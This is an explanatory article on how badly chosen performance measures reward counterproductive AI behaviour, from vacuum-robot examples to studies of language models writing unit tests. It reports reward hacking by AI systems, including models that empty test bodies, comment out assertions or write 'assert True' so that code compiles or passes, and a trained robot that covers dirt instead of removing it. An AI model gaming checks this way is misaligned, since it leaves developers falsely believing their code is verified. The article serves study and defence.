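# Irrational performance measures in AI agents: how optimising the wrong score produces counterproductive behaviour

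## What a performance measure is and what makes one irrational

A performance measure is the rule by which people score the behaviour of an AI agent, a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The score may serve as a reward in training, as a grade on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) or as the condition for finishing a job. People set a measure because they want something to happen in the world, and an agent can sometimes earn a high score by behaviour that does little for that purpose or works against it. Software testing offers a small example:

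```python
def test_apply_discount():
    result = apply_discount(200, 10)
    assert True
```

The last line is the check, and it passes whatever price the function returns, so the test fails only if the function crashes. An agent might write this test because its training or instructions favour tests that pass. A line comparing the result with the correct price would take more work and could fail.

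### Rational agents and the vacuum cleaner

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook on artificial intelligence, defines an ideal rational agent as one that always takes the action with the highest expected score on its performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and what it already knows. What is rational at a given moment therefore depends on the measure, the agent's perceptions, its knowledge, and the actions it can perform. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes according to their probability, so a rational action can still turn out badly. In Russell and Norvig's example, a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend acts rationally even if a cargo door falls off a passing airliner and crushes him.

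The designer's purpose is not one of the four, so an agent that writes `assert True` to satisfy a rule about passing tests may be doing exactly what the definition requires. Such behaviour is locally rational, meaning that it scores best on the given measure with the information and options available, whether or not the measure serves its purpose. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) uses a related "local and immediate" view, in which an action is rational if it is the best single action available at the time.

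Russell and Norvig insist that an outside observer set an objective performance measure, because an agent that graded itself could reach a perfect score by deceiving itself. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* also advises designing the measure around what one wants in the environment, not how one thinks the agent should behave. In its example, a designer scores a vacuum-cleaning robot by the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift. A rational robot can maximise that score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it all on the floor and cleaning it up again.

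Suppose the room has ten squares with one unit of dirt on each, and the robot can suck up or dump one unit per step for 100 steps, with no time lost in moving. A robot that stops once the room is clean collects ten units in ten steps and scores 10. A robot that uses the remaining 90 steps to dump dirt and suck it up again gains a point every two steps, which adds 45 points for a total of 55. Over 1,000 steps, the first robot would still score 10 and the second would score 505.

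The later edition suggests awarding one point for each clean square at each time step. A robot that only cleans earns 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 points while it clears the squares and 10 points in each of the remaining 90 steps, for a total of 955. A robot that repeatedly dumps and re-collects one unit of dirt has only nine clean squares after each dump, so it loses one point for each of its 45 dumps and ends with 910. Dumping can never raise the number of clean squares, so the robot no longer has an incentive to do it.

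| Behaviour over 100 steps | Dirt collected | Points for clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the room, then stop | 10 | 955 |
| Clean the room, then dump and re-collect one unit at a time | 55 | 910 |
| Clean the room, then repeatedly dump everything and re-collect it | 55 | 530 |
| Dump and re-collect one unit for 90 steps, then clean the room | 55 | 100 |

The last three rows all get the top score for dirt collected, 55, but the floor is clean for most of the shift in one and filthy for most of it in another. A designer who saw only that score could not tell which robot was at work.

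The better measure also has gaps. It doesn't penalise movement, so a robot that has finished cleaning can move back and forth forever without lowering its score. The textbook suggests adding penalties for electricity use and noise. An average over time also doesn't distinguish a robot that does a mediocre job throughout from one that cleans energetically and then takes long breaks. The textbook calls the choice between them a deep philosophical question and leaves it to the reader, which seems fair because the answer depends on what the designer wants, and no measure can determine that.

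The designer also needs a way to count clean squares. Russell and Norvig concede in the 1995 edition that finding out how clean the floor is takes more than weighing the dirt. In practice the designer installs a sensor and uses its reading as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a purpose nobody can measure directly.

### Rewards and proxies in reinforcement learning

Many agents learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, training in which behaviour that earns a higher reward becomes more likely. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the basic loop in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a number, the reward, and a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The return is the sum of the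 rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than early ones. The goal of training is a high return, so an agent may learn to give up reward now for more later.

Sutton and Barto place the computation of the reward in the environment because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. This boundary is a convention, and it is hard to maintain for some software agents. For example, a coding agent that can edit the test files has considerable control over its own score.

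Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a version of the cleaning robot with a sensor. The floor is a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one a disposal bin. The robot can move, vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward counts every cell where the sensor does not detect dirt, including covered cells, while the true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin. Osei first tested two handwritten policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered all the dirt averaged a proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while the policy that always carried dirt to the bin averaged a proxy reward of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6. Osei then trained a small neural network for 500 episodes on the proxy reward, not the true reward, with some extra guidance towards the dirt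 and the bin. It ended with a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0.

Scoring well by a measure in a way that defeats its purpose is usually called reward hacking. Osei designed the gap between measure and purpose deliberately and trained on a single layout, so the experiment does not show how often such gaps occur. It does show that the textbook's advice can fail at the last step. "Count the clean squares" is a measure of the environment, but covering dirt with a rug defeated it. The two handwritten policies scored almost the same, so the sensor did not favour hiding the dirt. However, covering takes one action and disposal takes several, so random exploration in training finds covering far more easily.

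Benchmark grades and stopping conditions have the same weakness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns evaluators that their scoring functions must capture what they intend to measure and be hard for the model to game. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) extends the point to agents that work in a loop and judge for themselves when they are done. It argues that the stopping condition is also a reward specification, although most research on reward hacking has not treated it as one.

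### Three grades of mismatch

Let M be the performance measure, and let U be a number that is higher when the designer's purpose is better served. Each behaviour open to the agent has an expected value under M and another under U. M can be wrong for U in three ways, each more serious than the last.

- **Ranking mismatch.** For some pair of behaviours a and b, M(a) > M(b) but U(a) < U(b).
- **Misplaced optimum.** The behaviour with the highest M has a lower U than some other behaviour open to the agent.
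- **Harmful optimum.** The behaviour with the highest M has a lower U than doing nothing.

A ranking mismatch is very common and often harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call any proxy with such a mismatch "hackable", and they show formally that almost any proxy has one if every possible behaviour is allowed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise counts a reward as misspecified whenever it does not preserve the order of the designer's preferences.

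In one example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, and receives one point per room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 points and is worth 2.5, while cleaning the kitchen earns 1 point and is worth 3, so the points rank these two options in the wrong order. (If the kitchen were worth only 2, a worse set of rooms would never earn more points than a better one.) A robot with time for all three rooms will still clean them all, which is also best for the owner. The mismatch starts to matter if time is short and the kitchen takes as long as the other two rooms together, because the robot then earns the most points by cleaning the attic and bedroom, although the owner would be better off with a clean kitchen.

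So whether a measure rewards counterproductive behaviour depends on what the agent can do as well as on the formula. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Helmert, 2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of Basel, scores a vacuum robot +1 for each dirty room it cleans, in a house where nothing changes except through the robot's own actions. This is close to the dirt-collected measure, but the slides' plain cleaning robot is perfectly rational by it. The robot can only move, vacuum and wait, so it has no way to make dirt and nothing scores higher than cleaning. If it were later given a way to dump dirt, it could score more by dumping dirt and cleaning it up again, and tests on the old model would not have shown the problem.

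The robot with the dump button has a misplaced optimum. If U is the number of clean squares summed over time, the top-scoring behaviours in the table reach a U of at most 910, compared with 955 for cleaning once and stopping, though all of them still beat leaving the dirt where it lies. The optimum becomes harmful when the floor starts clean. In the 1995 edition, the robot brings in a load of dirt each morning so that it has something to clean. With ten clean squares, doing nothing for 100 steps gives a U of 1,000. A robot that brings in a unit of dirt and sucks it up 50 times over scores 50 on dirt collected but at most 950 on U, so the owner would do better not to run it.

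Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that this last threshold deserves more attention, because theoretical work mostly compares an agent with the best possible behaviour and so cannot distinguish disappointing performance from harmful performance. They instead compare it with the value the designer would get if nobody deployed the agent. Performance below that baseline is detrimental, though not necessarily catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase. The baseline differs slightly from an idle agent, since people carry on with their own work when there is no agent. That difference could matter for the test at the head of this section. A developer with no test knows that the function is unchecked, but one who sees a pass may believe it has been checked. If that belief stops anyone from writing a real test, the result is worse than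 if the agent had not been deployed.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a different threshold. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy that optimises a plausible proxy does worse on the true reward than a "base policy", some ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The proxy is average speed, the true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commuting time, and the base policy imitates human drivers. Cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,400, which roughly means that commuters would have been better off without the system.

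These definitions do not make M itself irrational, because only agents that make choices can be rational or irrational. "Irrational measure" is a loose phrase for a measure with a misplaced or harmful optimum. Strictly, the irrational act is choosing that measure for that purpose. But Russell and Norvig judge a choice by what the chooser knew and could do, so a designer who weighs the dirt because no affordable sensor can see the floor may have chosen well. The choice is irrational when the designer could have used a better measure and could have foreseen the failure.

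*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey, finds that the field has no unified definition of a rational agent. It also argues that language models can look irrational without failing at the goals of their training, because people judge them by other metrics.

### Bad measures, malfunctions and wrongly learned goals

A poor result can come from a malfunction rather than a bad measure. An agent that malfunctions fails by its own measure. For example, a robot whose wheel jams after three units scores only 3 for dirt collected and needs repair. Qian and colleagues measure such failures by subtracting the value of the action the agent took from the value of the best action in that situation. They call the difference the rational value loss, and it is zero for a perfectly rational action. They also point out that an agent can learn the right values and still fail to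 act on them. The re-dumping robot has no rational value loss, because every step it takes is correct when judged by dirt collected.

A third possibility is that the measure was sound but the agent learned the wrong thing from it. Suppose a designer rewards the robot for clean squares and counts them accurately, but trains it only in rooms where the dirt lies along the walls. The robot may learn to follow walls. In those rooms it scores as well as a robot that looks for dirt, so no reward could separate the two behaviours. In a room with dirt in the middle, it will competently circle the edge and leave the dirt where it is. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. More varied training rooms would probably help, but a new reward would not.

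One can often tell the three apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the measure in use. If the score is high, the measure is at fault. If it is low, the fault is in the agent, which may have failed at its task or succeeded at a different one.

The test is harder to apply to language models because the measure used in training is seldom the same as the task in use. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a flawed reward during training from exploiting a flawed task description after deployment, as when a model in a sales job reaches its quota by logging an invalid sale. The paper adds that the second may often grow out of the first. Suppose a model writes `assert True` for a user who asked for a careful test and did not say it had to pass. The model has failed to do what the user asked, and if its training rewarded passing tests, it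 is also repeating what a bad measure taught it.

### Terms from software testing

Much of the evidence about bad measures comes from programming, where scores are cheap to compute. The terms are easiest to follow on the function behind the opening example, which takes a percentage off a price and treats any discount above 100 per cent as 100:

```python
def apply_discount(price, percent):
    if percent > 100:
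        percent = 100
    return price - price * percent / 100
```

A **unit test** is a short program that runs one piece of code, such as this function, and reports pass or fail. Developers collect these tests in a test suite and run it after each change to check whether they have broken anything. A test that cannot fail is useless for this purpose.

An **assertion** is the line in a test that states what must be true for the test to pass. For example, `assert apply_discount(200, 10) == 180` fails if the function returns anything but 180. A trivial assertion, such as `assert True`, always or nearly always holds, whatever the tested code does. The opening test can still catch a crash, since a crash stops the program before the last line, but it cannot catch a wrong price.

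The **test oracle** is whatever decides if the output is right. This is usually the assertions, but it can also be a person reading the output or an older version of the program. The expected value, such as 180 for ten per cent off 200, must come from somewhere other than the code under test, because that code may be wrong. If an agent runs the function and copies its output into an assertion as the expected value, the test will pass today but will also preserve any existing bug.

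**Coverage** is the share of the code's lines or branches that the tests run. Calling the function with a discount of 10 runs two of the three lines in its body and skips the one that resets the percentage. Adding a call with a discount of 150 brings line coverage to 100 per cent. Coverage would still be 100 per cent if the tests' only assertion were `assert True`, because it measures which lines ran, not whether the tests checked the result.

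The **mutation score** is meant to measure the checking itself. A tool plants small bugs in the code, one at a time, and counts the share that make at least one test fail. For this function, three such bugs would be changing the minus sign to a plus, changing the division to a multiplication, and deleting the cap at 100. The opening test passes with each of them, so it scores zero out of three. Asserting that the first call returns 180 catches the two arithmetic bugs, and asserting that a discount of 150 brings the price to 0 catches the missing cap. A perfect score is not always possible, because some changes don't affect what the code does. Changing `>` to `>=`, for example, only resets a discount of 100 to 100, so no test can detect it.

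## Test generators that only have to compile and pass

A shop takes 10 per cent off the price when a customer orders ten or more of an item:

```python
def bulk_price(price, quantity):
    if quantity >= 10:
        return price - price * 10 / 100
    return price
```

Suites A and B below make the same two calls, but only Suite B checks the results:

```python
# Suite A
def test_large_order():
    bulk_price(100, 10)
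    assert True

def test_small_order():
    bulk_price(100, 9)
    assert True

# Suite B
def test_large_order():
    assert bulk_price(100, 10) == 90

def test_small_order():
    assert bulk_price(100, 9) == 100
```

Both suites pass and both have full coverage. They differ only when the function is wrong, as four planted bugs show:

| Change to the function | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| None | passes | passes |
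| Boundary: `>=` becomes `>` | passes | fails (100, not 90) |
| Constant: the discount becomes 20 per cent | passes | fails (80, not 90) |
| Operator: the minus becomes a plus | passes | fails (110, not 90) |
| Return value: the last line returns 0 | passes | fails (0, not 100) |

Suite B catches all four bugs and Suite A catches none. Suppose the programmer had introduced the boundary bug by mistake, so that the shipped code reads `quantity > 10`. Suite B correctly fails, because a customer who orders exactly ten pays full price. Suite A still passes. Its coverage drops because both calls now skip the discount line, but ordering 11 instead of 10 restores it. A rule that rewards passing tests therefore scores the suites equally when the code is right and scores Suite A higher when it has a bug.

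A test generator usually cannot confirm that the code is correct. If p is the chance that the code contains a bug Suite B would catch, Suite B passes with probability 1 − p, or less if the generator gets an expected value wrong. Suite A passes unless the function crashes. Suite A is therefore the locally rational choice for any p above zero, and it takes less work to write. The measure has a misplaced optimum, and a coverage requirement would not fix this, because Suite A can meet that requirement too.

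Coverage is a weak guide to test quality. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) found no strong correlation between a suite's coverage and its effectiveness, and *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) cites this finding as its reason for judging tests by the real bugs they find. Low coverage is still a useful warning, since no test can catch a bug in a line it never runs.

### Ten rounds of compiler errors

Language models have written tests much like the invented Suite A when their only feedback came from a compiler. *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation* (Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein, 2026) compares four models released between May and August 2025: GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder. The models wrote unit tests for two C++ programs. One was a component of SAP HANA, a commercial database system whose private source code the models cannot have seen in training. The other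 was LevelDB, a small open-source storage library from Google, whose code and tests are almost certainly in the training data.

In the main task, a model received a source file, the first 50 lines of an existing test file as a sample of the project's conventions, and instructions to write comprehensive tests of normal operation, edge cases and error conditions. The researchers' software then tried to compile the result (translate it into a program that can run). If that failed, the model got its code back with the compiler's error log and tried again, up to ten times. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Generated Unit Tests* (Bekmyradov, 2026), the technical report behind the paper, reproduces the repair prompt. It contains an instruction to produce a version that compiles and resolves the error, but no instruction to keep the assertions.

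As intended, the loop raised the share of GPT-5's test files that compiled from 27.0 to 87.3 per cent, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.7 to 50.8 per cent. In a second task, where the models extended a cut-down set of human tests, GPT-5's share rose from 44.6 to 99.2 per cent.

But as the rounds went on, the models increasingly removed errors by emptying test bodies, commenting out assertions (turning them into notes that the compiler ignores) or replacing them with trivial ones. In a pilot with 20 rounds, Bekmyradov found that most useful results appeared within the first five, while later attempts often produced empty or trivial tests. If an assertion calls a function that does not exist, the model can make the file compile either by finding the function's real name or by deleting the line.

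Some weak tests were harder to spot than `assert True`. In Bekmyradov's example, the test creates a list containing 10, 20 and 30, then checks that it has three elements with those values. These assertions could fail, but they check only the most basic behaviour and none of the edge cases or errors the test was supposed to cover.

After the loop finished, the researchers ran each test on its own, dropped those that failed or crashed, and measured how many planted bugs the rest caught. The table gives these mutation scores, in per cent, for the first of two runs. Some prompts included header files, which declare the types and functions that a source file uses.

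| Who wrote the tests | SAP HANA, source only | SAP HANA, with headers | LevelDB, source only | LevelDB, with headers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.25 | 25.14 | 100.00 | 98.24 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.39 | 17.49 | 100.00 | 99.89 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 6.18 | 9.20 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.39 | 10.60 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| People, cut-down suite | 30.41 | 30.41 | 37.32 | 37.32 |
| People, full suite | confidential | confidential | 52.79 | 52.79 |

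On SAP HANA, the cut-down suite kept only 253 of the 2,323 human-written test functions but still caught more planted bugs than any model's complete suite. Much of this gap would not have shown up in line coverage. With header files, Claude 4 Sonnet's tests ran 62.11 per cent of the lines, close to the cut-down human suite's 66.71 per cent, but caught little more than half as many planted bugs. They ran slightly more lines than GPT-5's tests, which caught many more bugs.

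The LevelDB scores are less impressive than they look. One generated test was a near copy of the original, which suggests recall from training. The human baseline is also artificially low, because Bekmyradov left out some broad test suites, one of which alone caught nearly 99 per cent of the planted bugs. With those suites included, the human-written tests also scored 100 per cent. Qwen3-Coder's source-only tests ran just 63.45 per cent of LevelDB's lines, so a perfect score was possible only because all the counted bugs were in those lines.

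When Gemini 2.5 Pro extended the human-written tests on SAP HANA, it gave some new tests the same names as existing ones, so hollow tests replaced real ones. In both runs, line coverage ended up lower than with the human-written tests alone, in one case falling from 71.90 to 65.20 per cent. Some of the loss came instead from unstable tests that passed alone but failed alongside others, which led the pipeline to discard whole suites.

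The study covers only one component of SAP HANA, because planting bugs throughout the system would have taken several years of computation. The researchers ran each configuration only twice. They also do not report how many tests the models emptied, so the experiment shows that this happened but not how much of the low mutation scores it explains. The next section covers how often weak tests turn up in real projects.

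### Whether the models knew too little

Bekmyradov and colleagues also offer an explanation largely unrelated to the measure. The models lacked information about how SAP HANA is organised, so they invented functions, left out required files and failed to set up the objects under test. Header files supplied some of this information, and GPT-5's mutation score rose from 10.25 to 25.14 per cent. The other three models also improved, and the second run showed the same pattern. Header files made little difference on LevelDB, for which the models probably already had the information.

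The repair prompt was the same with and without header files, so a better measure cannot explain the gain. The number of files that compiled cannot explain it either, because it rose by only about an eighth for GPT-5 while the model's mutation score more than doubled. Mutation score divided by line coverage roughly measures how much of the code they run the tests check. For GPT-5 this ratio rose from 0.22 to 0.41, not far from the 0.46 of the cut-down human suite. The model therefore wrote tests that checked more when it had the header files, even though the loop still required only that the tests compile.

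Lack of knowledge therefore explains much of this behaviour, but not why a model that cannot write a working test submits an empty one. A person in that position might report that they could not work out how to create the object. The prompts ruled this out by forbidding any explanation or comment outside the code. The measure also counted an empty test as a success, while a file that still failed to compile counted as a failure.

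The compile-only rule did much less visible harm on LevelDB. It would have accepted empty tests there too, but most files compiled within a round or two, so deleting anything would have gained little. The models had been asked for comprehensive tests and wrote real ones when they could. As with Osei's cleaning robot, when good and bad behaviour get the same score, which one appears can depend on how difficult each is.

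In this study, then, the trouble seems to have needed both a rule that accepted empty tests and code unfamiliar enough to make real tests difficult. The comparison is not clean, because LevelDB is also smaller and simpler than the SAP HANA component. A cleaner experiment would keep the SAP HANA code and change the feedback. The conclusion also depends on the agent. These models were following prompts, and the loop did not train them. An agent that had learned to maximise compilation and nothing else might write empty tests for LevelDB as well. (A later section looks at models trained on test results.)

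Bekmyradov and colleagues go further and take the results as evidence that language models lack robust reasoning. That is hard to accept, because if a few extra files more than double a model's score, much of what it lacked was information.

### Tools that throw failing tests away

Compiling became a target for good reason. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024) ran generated tests against known defects and found that, on average, 87.13 per cent of the defects could not be detected because the tests did not compile. When valid tests missed a defect, it was usually because they never tried the inputs that trigger it.

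Several tools went on to require that tests pass. This also makes sense, because a failing generated test is often wrong, and developers will stop using a tool that keeps raising false alarms. A passing test also guards against later mistakes if the current code is right, but the requirement causes problems when that code is wrong.

Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, tried three tools on 287 faulty programs by students in an introductory Python course. CoverAgent discards any test that does not compile, fails on the current code or adds no coverage, and it discourages the model from writing more tests like the failed ones. CoverUp asks the model for tests of uncovered lines and sends failures back for repair. GitHub Copilot, the comparison, proposes tests without running them. Mathews and Nagappan ran the output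 on both the faulty program and a correct solution:

| Result | GitHub Copilot | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on faulty code, passes on correct code | 194 | 470 (discarded) | 400 (discarded) |
| Fails on both | 66 | 1,296 (discarded) | 235 (discarded) |
| Passes on both | 15 | 116 | 29 |
| Passes on faulty code, fails on correct code | 12 | 171 | 62 |

The last row counts suites in which the expected result is the wrong one produced by the bug. They made up 4.2 per cent of Copilot's suites, 59.6 per cent of those CoverAgent kept and 68.1 per cent of those CoverUp kept. CoverUp produced no suite for the other 196 programs.

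The two filtering tools caught no bugs because every program was faulty and every suite had to pass on it, so a suite could only miss the bug or treat it as correct behaviour. The first row shows that GPT-4o, the model behind both tools, wrote hundreds of tests that would have revealed a bug, but the tools discarded them. The failure therefore lay more in the rule for keeping tests than in the model's ability to write them. The filter also removed many bad tests. Nearly three quarters of those CoverAgent discarded also failed on the correct code, compared with only 37 per cent for CoverUp.

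The shop's discount function shows how a generated test can preserve a bug. If the shipped code mistakenly reads `quantity > 10`, CoverAgent discards the test that expects 90 for an order of ten. CoverUp reports to the model that the test expected 90 and got 100, and the easiest repair is to change the 90 to 100. The test then passes, but it will fail when someone corrects the function. This is worse than having no test, because the failure makes the correction look like a mistake.

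Mathews and Nagappan found a real case in SymPy, a mathematics library for Python, whose Morse code table had the wrong entry for the digit 1 from January 2016 to May 2019. When they ran CoverAgent and CoverUp on the faulty version, both discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

Even when their output isn't filtered, models can write tests that treat a bug as correct behaviour. Mathews and Nagappan describe a function called `find_sum` that returns one more than the sum of its two arguments. Copilot wrote a test asserting that the sum of 1 and 2 is 4. The function had no description, so its name was the only hint that the code was wrong.

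The harm the filter does in practice depends on how often the code is wrong when the tests are written, and Mathews and Nagappan used only faulty programs. By contrast, in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 13,001 generated tests that had failed on a newly proposed code change and checked how many passed on the previous version. A pass there would suggest that the change had broken something. Only 29 tests passed, or 0.2 per cent. This count leaves out tests that failed on both versions, which may have found older bugs. Even so, sending every failing test to engineers would waste a great deal of their time.

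Meta's newer system looks for bugs by generating what Becker and colleagues call catching tests, which must fail on the proposed change and pass on the previous version. Neither `assert True` nor `assert False` qualifies, since each gives the same result on both versions. An intended change in behaviour can also make a test fail, so language models and handwritten rules first screen out likely false alarms. In the autumn of 2025 the team contacted engineers about 41 suspicious changes. The engineers confirmed eight bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Most of the alarms were false, but engineers could dismiss one in a few minutes because the team described the changed behaviour and asked whether it was intended.

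Other recent work similarly requires tests to fail while a bug is present and pass once it is fixed. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test* (2026) has an agent write such a test together with the fix. Microsoft's *TestExplora* benchmark applies the same requirement to 2,389 test-writing tasks from real software projects.

The older approach is still in use. Meta, for example, guards against future changes with tools that discard failing tests. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, found that a plain prompt with up to five rounds of repair now beats CoverUp and three other specialised tools, with a mutation score of 33.82 per cent against CoverUp's 26.26. But the plain prompt asks for full coverage, the repair loop sends failures back to the model for correction, and the researchers removed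 any tests that still failed before scoring. Almost 43 per cent of the generated tests did not pass. Konstantinou and colleagues treat these as defects to fix, but some may have been correct tests of faulty code.

### Feeding planted bugs back to the generator

Checking whether a test catches bugs requires two versions of the code that behave differently. A developer who wants tests for a new function has only one version, but a tool can create more by planting bugs in it. Bekmyradov and colleagues suggest planting bugs inside the repair loop, so that the model receives both the compiler's errors and the planted bugs its tests missed.

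*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind called AdverTest. One language model writes tests for a function while another plants single-line bugs in it. The system runs the tests on every altered version. For each bug that no test caught, it tells the test writer what changed, for instance that `x + y` became `x - y`, and asks for a test that passes on the original and fails on the altered version. The second model then plants more bugs in lines that the tests do not run and in lines where earlier bugs went uncaught, and the cycle repeats.

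Suite A would not satisfy this rule, because it passes with both `>=` and `>`. The boundary bug would be returned as a target, and only a test that checks the price of exactly ten items can distinguish the two versions. Coverage feedback would not prompt that test. If a suite already contains orders of 9 and 11, an order of 10 runs no new lines, so a tool like CoverAgent would discard the test even on correct code. Becker and colleagues cite earlier work at Meta in which about half of the tests that found planted bugs added no coverage.

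Chang and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on 50 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java programs, using the same language model each time:

| Feedback to the test writer | Real bugs detected | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None, a single round of tests | 26% | 68.62% |
| Lines that no test runs | 34% | 80.33% |
| Notice that some planted bugs escaped, without details | 40% | 77.52% |
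| Details of escaped bugs, planted by a rule-based tool | 46% | 85.71% |
| Details of escaped bugs, planted by a language model | 54% | 88.17% |

The tests detected 17 bugs with coverage feedback and 27 with full details of the escaped bugs. With only 50 bugs, the smaller differences could be chance, but this one is substantial. This comparison is close to the experiment missing from the SAP HANA study, since the feedback changes while the model and the code stay the same. In a larger comparison on 200 bugs, EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests with high coverage, ran 69.45 per cent of the lines and detected 44.36 per cent of the bugs. AdverTest, with the same model as in the table, ran fewer lines (60.50 per cent) but detected more bugs (57.05 per cent).

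*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports mutation scores of about 89 per cent from similar feedback on two collections of small programs. This is weaker evidence than results on real bugs, which provide an independent check, because the system was designed to raise the mutation score.

The method can also improve tests that people wrote. *Probe to Generate* (2026) applies it to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that measures coding agents' performance by whether their fixes to real software problems pass the project's own tests. For 77 per cent of the tasks, at least one altered version of the correct fix still passed. Adding tests to close these gaps lowered the success rates of the ten leading repair agents by 4.2 to 9.0 per cent.

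Tests with a high mutation score can still miss real bugs, because the score depends on where the tool plants its bugs. When Chang and colleagues adapted AdverTest to Python, it detected only 7 of 12 real bugs at first, because many of the relevant lines had no planted bug. It detected 11 once it also planted bugs in those lines. Bugs caused by missing code are even harder to detect, since there is no line to alter. AdverTest did find one such bug, missing error handling, but only because it was working from the repaired program, which contained that code.

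The score can also be gamed. Some tools plant bugs by editing the source file, and a test could catch them all by checking that the file has not changed. That test would get a perfect score without ever calling the function, and it would fail after every legitimate edit.

The most serious weakness is that a mutation score treats the current code as correct. Suppose again that the shop's function ships with `quantity > 10`, and consider this suite:

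```python
# Suite C
def test_ten_items():
    assert bulk_price(100, 10) == 100

def test_eleven_items():
    assert bulk_price(100, 11) == 90
```

Suite C passes on the faulty code with full coverage and catches all four kinds of planted bug: a different discount, a plus instead of the minus, a last line that returns 0, and a changed boundary. But the changed boundary replaces `>` with `>=`, which makes the program correct, so the suite gets its perfect mutation score partly by failing on the correct program. Suite B's test for an order of ten fails on the shipped code, so a pipeline like the one in the SAP HANA study would remove that test before computing the score.

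Chang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They gave every tool in their comparison the repaired version of each program, because a tool given the faulty version would treat the faulty behaviour as correct. Their detection rates therefore measure how well the tests would catch a bug introduced into working code, not how well the tools find bugs that are already there.

Better assertions help only if the expected values are right. In *Agent-Based Test Assertion Generation via Diverse Perspective Aggregation*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) treat writing the assertion as a separate task. Their system, AssertMate, first works out which result to check, then predicts its correct value in three ways: by reasoning from the code, by looking at similar examples and by working through the problem step by step. Another model chooses among the answers. On Defects4J, AssertMate detected 46.25 per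 cent of bugs, compared with 37.32 per cent for the strongest earlier system tested. But a generator still needs the shop's rule to know that an order of exactly ten should get the discount, because it can't work that out from `quantity > 10` alone.

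## Tests that coding agents write in real projects

The test generators in the previous section followed a written rule, but in everyday projects the rule is mostly informal. A coding agent, a language model that can edit a project's files and run commands, usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. Automated checks run the tests on each proposal, and a busy maintainer may treat the change as finished if it includes test files and the checks pass. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that pull requests with more passing checks are more likely to be merged. Tests like Suite A meet both conditions without verifying anything, and several studies from 2026 help to show how often that happens.

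### Eight kinds of check

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents made to 2,807 open-source projects. They collected the lines that each pull request added to each test file, which gave 86,156 patches, and searched them for the assertion patterns of common testing frameworks. They then put each patch into one of eight categories:

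| Group | What the added lines contain | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | No assertion | `bulk_price(100, 10)` |
| Weak | Only checks that something exists | `assert price is not None` |
| Weak | Only true-or-false checks, with no value compared | `assert is_valid(order)` |
| Weak | Only checks that the code called a mock | `mailer.send.assert_called_once()` |
| Weak | Only a match with a snapshot | `expect(page).toMatchSnapshot()` |
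| Strong | A comparison with a value | `assert bulk_price(100, 10) == 90` |
| Strong | A check for an error, a type or a contained item | `assert "total" in receipt` |
| Strong | Two or more different kinds of strong check | the two lines above together |

A mock, such as a fake mail server, stands in for a real component, and a snapshot is a saved copy of earlier output. The line `assert True` would presumably count as a true-or-false check.

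The five weak categories accounted for 80.2 per cent of the patches. Another 11.3 per cent compared a value, and 5.7 per cent combined several strong checks. In newly created files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18 per cent for OpenAI's Codex to 67 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Code. Strong checks appeared in 18.2 per cent of patches when the agent was adding a feature and 25.6 per cent when it was fixing a bug.

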